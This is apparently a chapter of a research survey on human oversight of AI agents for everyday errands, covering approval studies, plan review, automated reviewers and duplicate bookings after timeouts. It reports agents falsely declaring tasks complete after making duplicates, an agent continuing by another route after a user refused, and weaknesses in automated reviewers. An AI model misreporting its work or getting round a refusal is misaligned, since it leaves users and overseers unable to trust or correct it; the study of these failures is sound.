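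## 2025–2026: What people catch and miss when asked to approve

If Instinct had asked Annica Benning before spending her store credit, she could have refused the swimsuit. An error is harder to catch when the user wants the order and only a detail is wrong, because the user has to find that detail.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), the largest experiment on everyday tasks, had 248 people supervise an agent on six simulated errands. The agent first wrote a numbered plan, then turned each step into one tool call. One group left everything to the agent. A second group checked each tool call and could approve, correct or replace it. A third could edit the plan but not the calls, and a fourth could do both. Participants earned a small bonus for each good plan and correct result, which gave them some reason to pay attention.

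| Task (state of the agent's plan) | No checks | Calls only | Plan only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exchange currency twice (flawed) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Repay a credit card (flawed) | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair (flawed) | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set and change alarms (correct) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book return flights (correct) | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
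| Plan a trip to Japan (correct) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average success | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The averages are too close to show that supervision helped overall, but it clearly mattered in three tasks. The currency plan put two exchanges into one step, but the agent made only one call per step, so it left out the second. Only people allowed to edit the plan could fix this, and few did. In the Japan task, the plan was fine but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request, so checking the calls helped. The alarm plan was already correct, and people who could edit it did worse.

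The TV repair produced a duplicate booking. The last step of the plan was to send the user the reservation number, but the agent had no tool for that. In the run that He and colleagues published, it submitted the repair request again instead. Someone reading the plan would have seen only a harmless step, sending the number. The duplicate became visible when the agent proposed the second call.

Most participants trusted the flawed plans. Among those who couldn't edit them, between 79% and 97%, depending on the plan, said they trusted it to give the right outcome. Taking part in the planning or the execution didn't make people better at telling right results from wrong ones, although it took more effort and lowered their confidence. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than today's models, so its success rates are out of date. People's willingness to trust a plausible plan may have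 changed less, and better models probably write more plausible plans.

### Errors that careful readers miss

An agent's log can repeat the agent's mistake. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked 12 employees of a technology company to use Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser and lists its steps. One participant had it add garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but only two were in the cart. The participant would have caught the error by checking the cart, but not by reading the log more carefully.

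In other cases people lacked a fact they needed. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six runs the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed they lived outside Washington state, which affects the price, so the answer could be wrong even when the arithmetic was correct.

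Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a new display that listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed, with links to the evidence for each. Twelve new participants judged answers with the old display and the new one, and half of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 73% with the old display to 77% with the new. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the small gain came from rejecting two fewer correct answers. People found errors faster with the new display, but they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

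These figures are rough because they come from only 12 participants, but *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment with 36 people, found a similar pattern in programming tasks. Participants who missed a hidden defect in the agent's work were often highly confident. They had checked the work, but in generic ways that couldn't have revealed the defect. Similarly, checking the dates and the guest's name on a booking won't reveal that the hotel is in the wrong town.

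### Approving 97% of requests

The largest counts of real approvals come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. Users accepted 93% of its permission requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97 of 100 requests if 97 were harmless. Judging how carefully people review requires knowing how they respond to the harmful requests.

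To test whether people notice dangerous permission requests, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check, similar to auto-review in OpenAI's Dots, blocked 89% of the same commands.

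Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention because they have had to approve so many requests. But fatigue doesn't explain why about five in six testers let the dangerous command through even early on, so asking less often would not by itself make people good reviewers.

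These testers may have been less careful than someone booking a holiday because they weren't working on their own projects. A line of code is also harder to judge than a hotel's name. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it published the study when it made the automated check the default. If users caught only 13.6% of booking errors, though, about 4.4 of the 5 serious errors per 100 tasks in OpenAI's early test would remain, even with the agent asking for approval 92% of the time.

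People also approve requests just to get rid of them. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" to dismiss permission requests, and only three said they read the requests carefully. Matt Robb chose a similar option when he set up Muse to sell his keyboard. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish rather than growing trust. An agent that used past approvals to decide when to stop asking could therefore stop too soon.

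*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the approval request showed a command without making its effect clear. Some reports involved both problems.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new Claude Code users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed, though it acknowledges that experienced users may also take on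 harder tasks, which need more correction.

Watching an agent work suits programming, where the programmer can usually test the code and restore an earlier version, but it works poorly for messages because the recipient may read one before the user can step in.

### One dinner, three points of review

Suppose a user asks an agent to book dinner for four at Rosa's on Friday and tell the others. Rosa's has two branches and charges $40 a head for no-shows. The agent writes a plan to find a table, book it and text the guests. The user could review this plan, the booking request just before the agent submits it, or the restaurant's record afterwards.

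| Problem | Plan | Request before booking | Restaurant's record afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user wanted to text the guests personally | Visible | Not visible | Too late if the agent has already texted them |
| The agent chose the wrong branch | Visible only if the plan names the branch | Visible if the request gives the address | Visible, if the user checks the address |
| The no-show charge is too high | Usually unknown | Visible if the request gives the terms | Visible, but the user is already bound by them |
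| The agent books twice after losing a reply | Not visible | Not visible in the first request | Visible if the user looks up every booking |
| The agent reports a table that doesn't exist | Not visible | Not visible | Visible |

The plan is the best place to correct a misunderstanding about the whole task, because nothing has happened yet. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites in four different ways. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies didn't improve people's chances of stopping such an action by nearly as much once it was under way. A good plan for dinner at Rosa's may keep the agent from texting the guests, but it won't help much if the agent later picks the wrong branch of the restaurant.

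People seem to engage with plans. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of single permission requests. This may be partly because a plan contains more to disagree with, and rejecting one is a natural way to ask for changes. The higher rejection rate doesn't show that people find the flaws in plans, and most participants in the experiment by He and colleagues didn't find them.

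An agent can also pause partway through a task so the user can check its work. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people deal with agents' mistakes. Typically, participants noticed a wrong result, went back through the steps to find the first error, corrected it and had the agent redo everything after it. Checking only at the end can waste a lot of work, while checking every step can take longer than doing the task by hand. The researchers built a model that decides where to place checks by weighing the time they take against the time spent redoing work.

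They then compared these intermediate checks with a single check at the end. Of 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks, and tasks took 13.5% less time with them. In the dinner example, a sensible time to check is after the agent has chosen a branch and found a table but before it books. The model counts only time, but a wrong booking can also cost money, which is a reason to check before booking even when redoing the work would be quick.

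When an agent asks for approval to book, the address, time and terms are all known for the first time, and the user has a last chance to refuse without consequences. Afterward, only the restaurant's record shows whether the booking went through. The agent's report is a poor substitute because, as *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out, the system that acted may also write the explanation and the statement that all is well. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) notes that users who don't rely on that report have to go through the record of the agent's steps themselves. Few people will do that for a dinner reservation.

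*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, some of whom used passing tests as a shortcut, treating them as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct. For a dinner booking, the nearest equivalent to a passing test is to look up all of the user's bookings at both branches for that Friday, but a correction may cost more the later the user looks.

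### What a useful request contains

Some agents ask only "Allow this action?" without giving any context, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs. A user can't catch an error from that. A request for the dinner could instead look like this:

> Book a table for four at Rosa's, 18 Mill Street, on Friday 11 December at 7:30 p.m.? There is no deposit. You can cancel free until noon on Thursday; after that, Rosa's charges $40 a head, $160 in total. Rosa's has two branches, and I chose the one nearer your home. You already have a table for two at Café Nord at 8 p.m. that evening.

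The full date shows which Friday the agent means, and the address lets the user notice the wrong branch. The agent's reason for choosing the branch lets the user see a hidden assumption and reject it. Participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues valued such lists of assumptions, and some used them to find errors. The user can judge from the cancellation terms how much care the decision needs. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly suggests that permission requests should show whether the user could recover from the action.

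The existing booking is the easiest detail to leave out of an approval request because it isn't part of the new booking. Including it would also expose a repeat booking after a lost reply, because the user would see that Rosa's already had a table in their name for 7:30. An action that is harmless alone can be harmful in combination with earlier ones. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes approval screens that address this problem by linking each proposed action to the agent's earlier ones and showing their combined consequences.

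The agent has to take these details from current records rather than its own memory, as with a hotel booking. The request for approval should also be worded neutrally. In the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), the permission requests describe the action without recommending approval.

Users also need more choices than yes and no. Several people in Grunde-McLaughlin's first study wanted to suggest an alternative, such as the other branch in this example, when the agent asked for approval. A plain refusal may not even stop the agent. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route. If a user refuses the table at Rosa's, the agent shouldn't treat this as permission to try the restaurant next door.

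### Asking rarely or asking every time

One argument for asking people to approve fewer actions is that few actions are hard to reverse. Anthropic had its model Claude classify nearly a million tool calls by agents that outside developers had built on its models. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, such as those that sent an email to a customer. An agent that asked only before those calls would ask about once in every 125, and its user might read each request more carefully. Anthropic argues that rules requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

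The 0.8% is probably too low for bookings. Almost half of the calls came from software engineering, where agents repeatedly read and edit files. A restaurant booking is also reversible in a narrow sense, even if cancelling it costs $160. The same analysis found some human involvement in 73% of calls, but Anthropic treats this as an upper bound because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

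Asking users less often also means something else has to stop the remaining errors. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined 21 research proposals and five commercial agents. In the commercial agents, the only alternative to repeated requests was often an automatic reviewer over which the user had little or no control.

The automatic reviewer in Claude Code did far better than the paid testers, but it has weaknesses that matter for bookings. In Anthropic's test of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, an earlier version of the reviewer let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent, for example because the user had approved something similar before. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with it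 when the stakes are high.

The reviewer also sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, not the replies. Anthropic chose this design partly to keep hidden instructions in a reply from influencing the reviewer. But if an agent cancels a job by its number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. A reviewer built this way would have the same trouble with the two branches of Rosa's.

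The case for asking users to approve every time is that they often know things no reviewer does, such as which friend they meant or that they no longer want to go out on Friday. One participant in *Options, Not Clicks* thought it "better to be bothered than have catastrophic consequences" when personal data was at stake.

Asking every time is also less of a burden for bookings than for programming. If the agent asks only before it changes something, someone who books three dinners and a hotel in a month would get four requests, far fewer than the 50 in one session after which Anthropic's testers rarely refused.

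Approving messages is harder because an always-running agent might send dozens a day. The agent could group its requests, for example by asking once about all three texts to the dinner guests. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin's first study liked the idea of getting an agent's questions in a single interruption. But a wrong phone number is easier to miss in a list of three than in a request of its own, so an agent should still ask separately before writing to someone for the first time.

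## Autumn 2026: Experiments on why agents book twice

Even when a hotel booking has been approved, an agent may send it twice if the first attempt gets no clear answer. Between August and November 2026, several research groups tested what agents do in this situation and whether any rule for retrying is safe.

### One timeout, three possible outcomes

Suppose an agent sends a booking request to a hotel and its software reports a timeout after 30 seconds. The request may have failed, or the hotel may have made the booking but the acknowledgement got lost. Or the request may be stuck in a queue and go through a minute later, which is called a late commit. The agent sees the same timeout in all three cases.

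This timeline follows an agent that looks up the reservation before deciding whether to book again:

| Time | Request failed | Reply got lost | Request is delayed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | Agent sends the booking | Agent sends the booking | Agent sends the booking |
| 10 s | Nothing happens | Hotel books a room | Request waits in a queue |
| 30 s | Timeout | Timeout | Timeout |
| 40 s | Lookup finds nothing | Lookup finds the room | Lookup finds nothing |
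| 45 s | Agent books again | Agent stops | Agent books again |
| 90 s | One room | One room | First request goes through: two rooms |

When the request is delayed, the agent does what a sensible person would do and still books twice. Other responses to the timeout produce these numbers of rooms:

| Response to the timeout | Request failed | Reply got lost | Request is delayed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
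| Give up | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Book again at once | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Look up, and book again if nothing appears | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Send the booking again with its original idempotency key | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The lookup helps only if the hotel's records are up to date. If new reservations take two minutes to appear, an agent that checks after 40 seconds will miss a completed booking and make another.

Duplicates can also arise without a timeout. Some networks, designed to make sure a request arrives, may deliver it twice. The hotel then books two rooms, but the agent receives an ordinary confirmation and has no reason to check. Any of these faults might explain Muse's double hotel booking.

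### Nine models and a ledger

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, with 25,930 runs. Li, a researcher at Microsoft, built a simulated company called LIMBO with six services: social media, card billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Charging a card or sending an email twice raises the same problem as booking a hotel twice, though none of the services books hotels. The agents did 12 kinds of office work, such as charging two or three customers for an invoice and then emailing the finance team.

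Li could make a chosen write go wrong in 12 ways. Four were timeouts: the write never happened, it happened but the reply got lost, it happened after 90 seconds, or it happened after an unpredictable delay of 40 seconds to two hours. Two were server errors, one with the write carried out and one without. In another, a timeout hid that the service had completed half of a batch. In another, the network delivered the request twice. The last four were clear refusals, such as an outage, where the agent could tell that nothing had happened.

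The agents could look up records, wait on a simulated clock or ask a simulated human operator who knew the truth. At the end, they reported whether the task was complete and which actions they were unsure about. Li graded them against a ledger of everything the services had done, without relying on the agents' reports. A double charge counted as a duplicate even if the agent refunded it later, because the customer had still paid twice.

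The main comparison covered nine models from five companies. Li leaves GPT-4.1 out of the combined figures because it completed only 87% of its runs. The table shows the share of runs with a duplicate for each of the other models.

| Fault | Six strongest models | Two weaker models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timeout, reply lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| Server error, although the write took effect | 8% | 47% |
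| Timeout, write took effect after 90 seconds | 56% | about 70% |
| Network delivered the request twice | 74% | 75% |

The strongest models handle lost acknowledgements almost perfectly. After a timeout, they almost always check whether the write went through before acting again. When the write had never happened, the agents completed the task in 99% of runs and made a duplicate in only 0.6%, so they weren't just avoiding retries.

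Checking first didn't protect agents from late commits. In 297 of these runs the agent sent the write again within a minute, and 69% of those ended in a duplicate. Another 123 agents waited at least a minute before trying again, and all of them made a duplicate. Nearly all were using services whose records lagged. Suppose an agent sends an email, gets a timeout after 30 seconds and waits two minutes because the sent folder can be two minutes behind. It checks the folder at 150 seconds, but the email went out at 90 seconds and may not appear until 210. The folder is still empty, so the agent sends another email. The agent counted the two minutes from the timeout, but it needed to count them from when the email went out, which it couldn't know.

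Agents that never sent the delayed write again did far better, with a single correct result in 99% of 84 runs. This may explain part of the gap between models on late commits, where GPT-6 Astra made duplicates in 25% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 68%. In one run that Li published, Astra contacted the operator when it couldn't find its post, and the post appeared only once.

The strongest models made more duplicates with an unreliable lookup than with none. In runs where the write had taken effect or would do so, models without a lookup asked the operator 87% of the time and made duplicates 13% of the time. With a lookup, they relied on it and made duplicates about 30% of the time. The experiment favored asking for help, because Li's operator always knew the answer and replied in 15 simulated minutes, whereas a hotel's front desk might not.

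Li also ended every instruction with a sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once, which few people would add when asking for a hotel. When Li removed it for six of the models, the duplicate rate rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a lookup could resolve, and from 58% to 71% on late commits. On the resolvable faults, the rate rose from 29% to 51% for the weaker models and from 4% to 7% for the strong ones. The main results may therefore slightly understate how often agents duplicate ordinary requests.

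Sometimes the software around the model repeats a write without the model's knowledge. Many programs automatically resend a request that times out, which is harmless for a search. When Li added this behaviour, the share of runs in which everything was done exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The model could not have prevented the second charge, which went through before the model saw any reply.

Otherwise, the program that runs the model made little difference. Li tried three agent programs (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI) and found duplicates in 27% to 30% of runs, compared with 26% for a minimal program.

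### Why checking can't guarantee a single room

No strategy based only on checking works when commits are late, however capable the model is. Li proves this by comparing two situations that the agent can't tell apart.

Suppose an agent sends a booking request to a hotel that doesn't accept idempotency keys, and the request either fails for good or is delayed and goes through after a time *d*. Let *T* be the longest the agent takes to finish the job when the request has failed, and let *L* be the time a new reservation takes to appear in the hotel's records.

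1. If the request has failed, the only way to get a room is to send another one. An agent that always gets the room must therefore do so within time *T*.
2. If the request is only delayed, the agent sees exactly the same things until the reservation appears, at time *d* + *L*. It has had the same timeout and the same empty lookups.
3. The agent acts on what it sees, so if the delay is longer than *T* + *L*, it sends another request here too.
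4. The delayed request then goes through as well, and the traveller has two rooms.

If the rule allows 10 minutes and the records lag by two, any delay of more than 12 minutes produces a duplicate. An agent can avoid duplicates by never rebooking, but then it leaves the traveller without a room whenever the request really has failed. Using a better model doesn't help, because the proof doesn't depend on how the agent reasons.

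The proof does not apply if the hotel guarantees a limit on how long after the timeout a request can take effect. If that limit is two minutes, for example, the agent can wait two minutes plus the lag and then check the record. If the record is empty, the booking failed and the agent can safely try again. Li notes that few services publish such a limit.

### Why a key can

An idempotency key lets the hotel's system handle repeated requests, so the agent doesn't have to. The system carries out at most one request with a given key and answers any repeat with the original result.

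Li's second proof takes two lines. Every copy of the request carries the same key, including copies that the network delays or delivers twice, so the hotel makes at most one booking. The agent keeps sending the request until it gets an acknowledgement, so the hotel makes at least one. The hotel therefore makes exactly one booking, and the agent doesn't need to know which fault occurred.

The proof depends on three conditions that a real system can break. The first request must carry the key, because adding it only to the second does nothing about an unlabelled first request that is still on its way. The service must remember the key for longer than any delay. The key must also stay the same across retries, which a language model can fail to ensure. In two of Li's runs, the agent made a new key for its retry, once by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both runs ended in duplicates.

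Programs that create keys automatically can make similar mistakes. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tested a layer of software that looks up the result of earlier attempts before resending anything and also attaches a key. When faults were frequent, the layer cut the share of runs with a duplicate from 72% to 20% in a task that required sending one welcome message. That is still a lot for a system with both safeguards, and part of the cause may be lookups that returned old records, a weakness the researchers acknowledge. Their formula for the key also includes the approximate time, so a retry that falls into the next time interval would get a different key, but they didn't test this explanation. They ran each setting only 25 times, with one small model.

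A key that leaves out the time can instead block a second booking that the user wants. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a business system with 85 tools in which every write needs a key. The system computes the key from selected details of the request and remembers it for 24 hours. If a hotel computed its keys from the guest's name and the dates, a user who tried to book a second identical room for their parents would get the first confirmation back and no second room. A key should identify what the user asked for on one occasion, and the booking details may not distinguish two occasions. The paper reports how often agents completed their tasks but not how often they made duplicates.

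### Keys on every write, or an hour's wait

LIMBO originally accepted keys only for card charges and on one social network. Li then changed the services so that every write that could cause a duplicate accepted a key, and described the new field in the tools' instructions. Everything else stayed the same. Four models attached keys in 98% of the runs with a fault, and duplicates fell from 28% of runs to 4%.

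| Fault | Original services | Keys on every write |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timeout, reply lost | 9% | 4% |
| Server error, although the write took effect | 21% | 6% |
| Timeout, write took effect late | 61% | 9% |
| Timeout halfway through a batch | 25% | 0% |
| Network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% |

Late commits caused no duplicates when agents reused their original key, as they did in 432 of the retries Li counts. In another 56 retries, the agent had sent its first request without a key, and 68% of those went wrong. Most of the remaining errors are therefore slips that ordinary software can prevent by attaching the key itself. With that software added, the agents did everything exactly once in 99% of runs.

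Li also tested waiting, the escape that the first proof leaves open. When the late write always arrived after 90 seconds, a rule to wait two minutes before checking worked in 99% of runs, slightly better than the keys did as agents actually used them. Waiting is a good remedy when the limit is short and known. It did much worse when the delay could be anything from 40 seconds to two hours:

| Strategy, with unpredictable delays | Done exactly once | Average simulated time per task |
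| --- | --- | --- |
| No special rule | 34% | 3 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 67% | 6 minutes |
| Wait 15 minutes, then check | 71% | 14 minutes |
| Wait an hour, then check | 84% | 50 minutes |
| Keys on every write | 92% | 1 minute |
| Know exactly when each delayed write will arrive | 99% | 20 minutes |

No real agent could use the last strategy, which Li included to show the best that waiting can achieve. Even an hour wasn't enough in about a fifth of cases, because the write happened after that. The exact percentages depend on the range of delays, which Li chose without data from real services. For a hotel, an hour's wait would also be longer than Booking.com's price preview lasts, and the room might be gone by then.

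### When a retry is justified

If an agent books again without checking and the first request happened to fail, it gets exactly one room, and a test that counts rooms will mark it as correct. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) judge the decision separately from the result. They consider a retry justified if the service guarantees that reusing the original key will prevent a second effect, or if there is proof that the first attempt ended without taking effect and can't do so later. An empty lookup doesn't count as proof. They then replay each decision in every situation that fits what the agent saw: the request failed, it is still under way, or it succeeded and the record is out of date.

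The tasks come from software development, such as publishing a release, and the agent makes a single decision. The instructions explain how keys work and give the original key. Two of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, reused that key in all 40 tries in every version of the test.

A third model, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also right every time until the researchers added a second, useless key to the text. When they labelled it "Candidate recovery key", Luna used the original key in 10 of 40 tries. In 11 it used the useless one, which would create a duplicate in two of the three situations, and in 19 it left the task unresolved. When they labelled the same key "Alternative key string", Luna got 39 right. Other wordings gave similar results: Luna got 27 of 120 right with phrases containing "recovery key" and 113 with neutral ones.

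An agent that books travel handles many such codes. Its prompt may contain an old order number, a hotel's ID and the reference for a cancelled attempt, and a misleading label could lead a weaker model to pick the wrong one. Liu and colleagues tested only a few phrases on four tasks, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. The program can easily prevent this failure by storing the key itself, so that the model never has to choose it.

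The researchers also varied the order of the options when no key was available. Two models chose to retry 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" was listed first. A developer could therefore change how often an agent risks a duplicate booking just by reordering the options.

Tests of single decisions may make agents look more cautious than they are over a whole task. In one of these tests, GPT-5.6 Sol declined to claim a result in each of 128 tries. In Li's longer runs, the same model made duplicates after 65% of late commits. The settings differ, but an agent that is careful at one moment has many later chances to send the write again.

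### No duplicate, and no answer

An idempotency key can stop an agent from booking a second room, but it doesn't show whether the first booking went through. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) distinguished these two problems by crashing an agent's software at chosen moments and restarting it. The complete system keeps its own record of what it is about to do, attaches keys to its requests and, after a crash, queries the outside service to find out what happened. Xu compared it with simpler systems and with versions that lacked one part, in 7,513 trials on each of two computers.

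In 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request, the complete system never repeated an action, while each simpler system did so in 117. Xu then removed only the step of checking with the service what had happened. The system still made no duplicates, but in all 100 trials where the software crashed just after the action took effect, it couldn't determine whether the action had happened, something the complete system could always do.

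A traveller in this position has either one room or none, and doesn't know which. If they book at another hotel to be safe, they may end up with two rooms, and a key sent with the booking can't prevent that because neither hotel knows about the other. An agent therefore needs both to send a key when it books and to repeat the read-back until the hotel gives a definite answer.

Xu also found a way to prevent duplicates without keys. One action changed a case's status only if the case was still in the expected earlier state. When a simple system repeated that request, the service rejected it because the status had already changed. A hotel could similarly reject a second booking for the same guest and night unless the request is marked as being for an extra room.

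The complete system handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. That slowdown is serious for a company processing thousands of records, but a traveller wouldn't notice it. On the slower computer, the typical delay per action grew by about a tenth of a second. When the system couldn't save its evidence, it did not mark the action as finished, which left 75 of 100 trials unresolved. Xu replayed recorded model responses on a single machine with a purpose-built service, so these results concern the software and provide little evidence of how a model would behave after such a crash.

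### Reporting success after a duplicate

The agents in Li's main comparison produced duplicates in 1,279 runs. In 90% of these they reported the task as completed, and in 80% they also listed nothing as uncertain, so a person reading the report would have had no reason to look for a second charge.

Many of these false completion reports were probably honest mistakes, made when the agent had seen nothing to contradict them. With a late commit, the duplicate may not exist yet when the agent writes its report, so an immediate read-back would correctly show one room. A second lookup some hours later, while the traveller can still cancel for free, would catch duplicates that the first one can't.

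Agents that work through web pages have a more basic problem, because a page may show a success message when the action failed. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran 519 tasks on copies of seven kinds of website, once normally and once with an added obstacle. For some tasks, the site returned a success message but saved nothing, and the six main agents failed 70% of those runs. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, got the false confirmation and finished without opening the order to check whether its status had changed.

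Across all the obstacles, 54% to 85% of the runs that an agent declared finished had failed, depending on the model. These rates are high because the researchers designed the obstacles to cause trouble, so the rates don't predict how often an ordinary booking fails. With the same kinds of obstacle, people's success rate on a first attempt fell by 10 percentage points, while the agents' fell by 18 to 28.

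*Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents that relied on outdated notes from earlier tasks. Among runs that began with an outdated command, 94 of the 97 in which the agent checked the result afterwards succeeded, compared with one of the 184 in which it didn't. The agents chose for themselves whether to check, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap. Of 348 failed runs by agents with outdated notes and complete documentation, 347 ended with the agent reporting that the task was done.

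The situation also affects how often agents make false claims. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), the rate of false completion reports rose from 6.2% to 64.4% when the researchers took away a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. A travel-booking agent that hands the payment to a separate service might report a booking as complete when that service never finished it. The researchers made both changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

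It is harder to say how often users receive such reports. *Babysitting AI Agents* found that 10.3% of the failures people described online involved an agent misstating what it had done. That figure is a share of complaints, and it excludes false reports that users never discovered.

### Changing the model or the booking service

Li calculated how much of the variation in duplicates came from the model and how much from the service's rules, such as whether it accepts keys. For faults that an immediate lookup can resolve, the model accounted for 53% of the explained variation and the service for 30%. For late commits and double deliveries, the model accounted for 8% and the service for 81%.

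Better models are therefore a reasonable way to prevent duplicates caused by lost acknowledgements, and the strongest had almost eliminated them by September 2026. But when a request is still under way, even a better model can only stop and report that the outcome is unknown, which avoids booking a second room but may leave the traveller without any room. Booking exactly one room every time requires the service to accept keys or guarantee a short limit on delays.

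Software between the model and the service can prevent some duplicates. Li tested an idealized version that knew about every delayed request, and it still got only 87% of runs right with the original services. Nearly all the remaining duplicates came from double deliveries, which nothing on the agent's side can prevent. In one case, a more realistic safeguard raised GPT-6 Sol's duplicates after late commits from 50% to 71%. Its messages said that it would check before any retry, so the model asked the operator less often and resent more, but the safeguard couldn't detect delayed requests either.

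Some travel companies already provide what Li recommends. Prioticket's *Timeout Handling*, a guide for selling tickets, warns that a booking may exist despite a timeout, and the company lets apps repeat a request without creating a second booking. Google may resend a reservation if it gets no reply, so it includes a key and requires its partners' systems to treat the repeat as the same booking. Li's simulated office offered keys on only two of the 11 writes that could cause duplicates, so the results may understate the protection available to an agent that books through a programming interface.

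These faults also occur in real booking systems. ZentrumHub's *Booking Details API*, written for hotel-booking apps, uses the term "ghost bookings" for rooms that a supplier books after the app has stopped waiting. It recommends that apps keep checking for up to five minutes before showing the traveller an error. According to Expedia Group's *Handling booking requests*, 98% of bookings can finish within 30 seconds, but a few take several minutes. Expedia's lookup returns the same "not found" error whether a booking has failed or is still in progress, as in Li's proof. The company's solution is to send the booking again with the same reference number, which can't create a second booking.

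An agent could still go wrong by reading only part of the instructions. Expedia Group's *Common error responses* treats "not found" as evidence that the booking wasn't made once at least 90 seconds have passed. It also tells developers to use a unique reference number for each booking request, with some exceptions. An agent that followed this advice literally and chose a new number for its retry could book a second room if the first request was slow.

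Nobody has published how often such faults lead to duplicates on real booking sites. Expedia tells partners to expect up to 5% or 6% of booking calls to end in a server error, which can occur before or after the booking is made, but doesn't say how often each happens. Suppose the booking had been made in one error out of ten, an invented figure that could be much too high or too low. Then 100,000 calls would include up to 600 completed bookings that returned an error. An agent that always retried without a key would duplicate all of them. An agent that made duplicates 8% of the time, like the strongest models after Li's misleading server errors, would create up to about 50.

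Many agents book through ordinary web pages, where these remedies may not be available. The agent clicks a button and has nowhere to enter a key. The website may attach a hidden key, but the agent can't rely on it, and reloading the page might create a new one. Li's experiments used only programming interfaces, and Yin and colleagues didn't measure duplicate bookings, so the rate on web pages is still unknown.

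Without a key, the agent has to compare two risks. Let *q* be the chance that the first booking will still appear after a timeout and an empty lookup. Booking again is worthwhile if:

*q* × cost of an unwanted room < (1 − *q*) × cost of having no room

Suppose an unwanted, non-refundable room costs $400, and having no room costs $150 in trouble and higher prices. If *q* is 5%, booking again has an expected cost of $20 and giving up about $143, so the agent should book again. If *q* is 40%, the expected costs are $160 and $90, so it should wait or ask. Free cancellation makes the unwanted room much cheaper and favours booking again, as long as someone notices the second room in time to cancel it. The traveller can estimate both costs, but only the booking site has the data to estimate *q*.

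## 2024–2026: Undoing an agent's action, and what it costs

If a user can cancel a wrong booking for free, the agent may not need to ask before making it. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that agents act first and people check the results, arguing that checking results is often easier than judging an action in advance. The paper compares this to tasting a cake instead of checking the recipe, but accepts that checking the process may be better for something like an audit report.

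Some of the errors people find this way will already have done harm, so the proposal depends on undo and, for actions that nobody can undo, on a damage limit that the user sets in advance. A user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but not give the agent access to a bank account.

### Undo and damage limits

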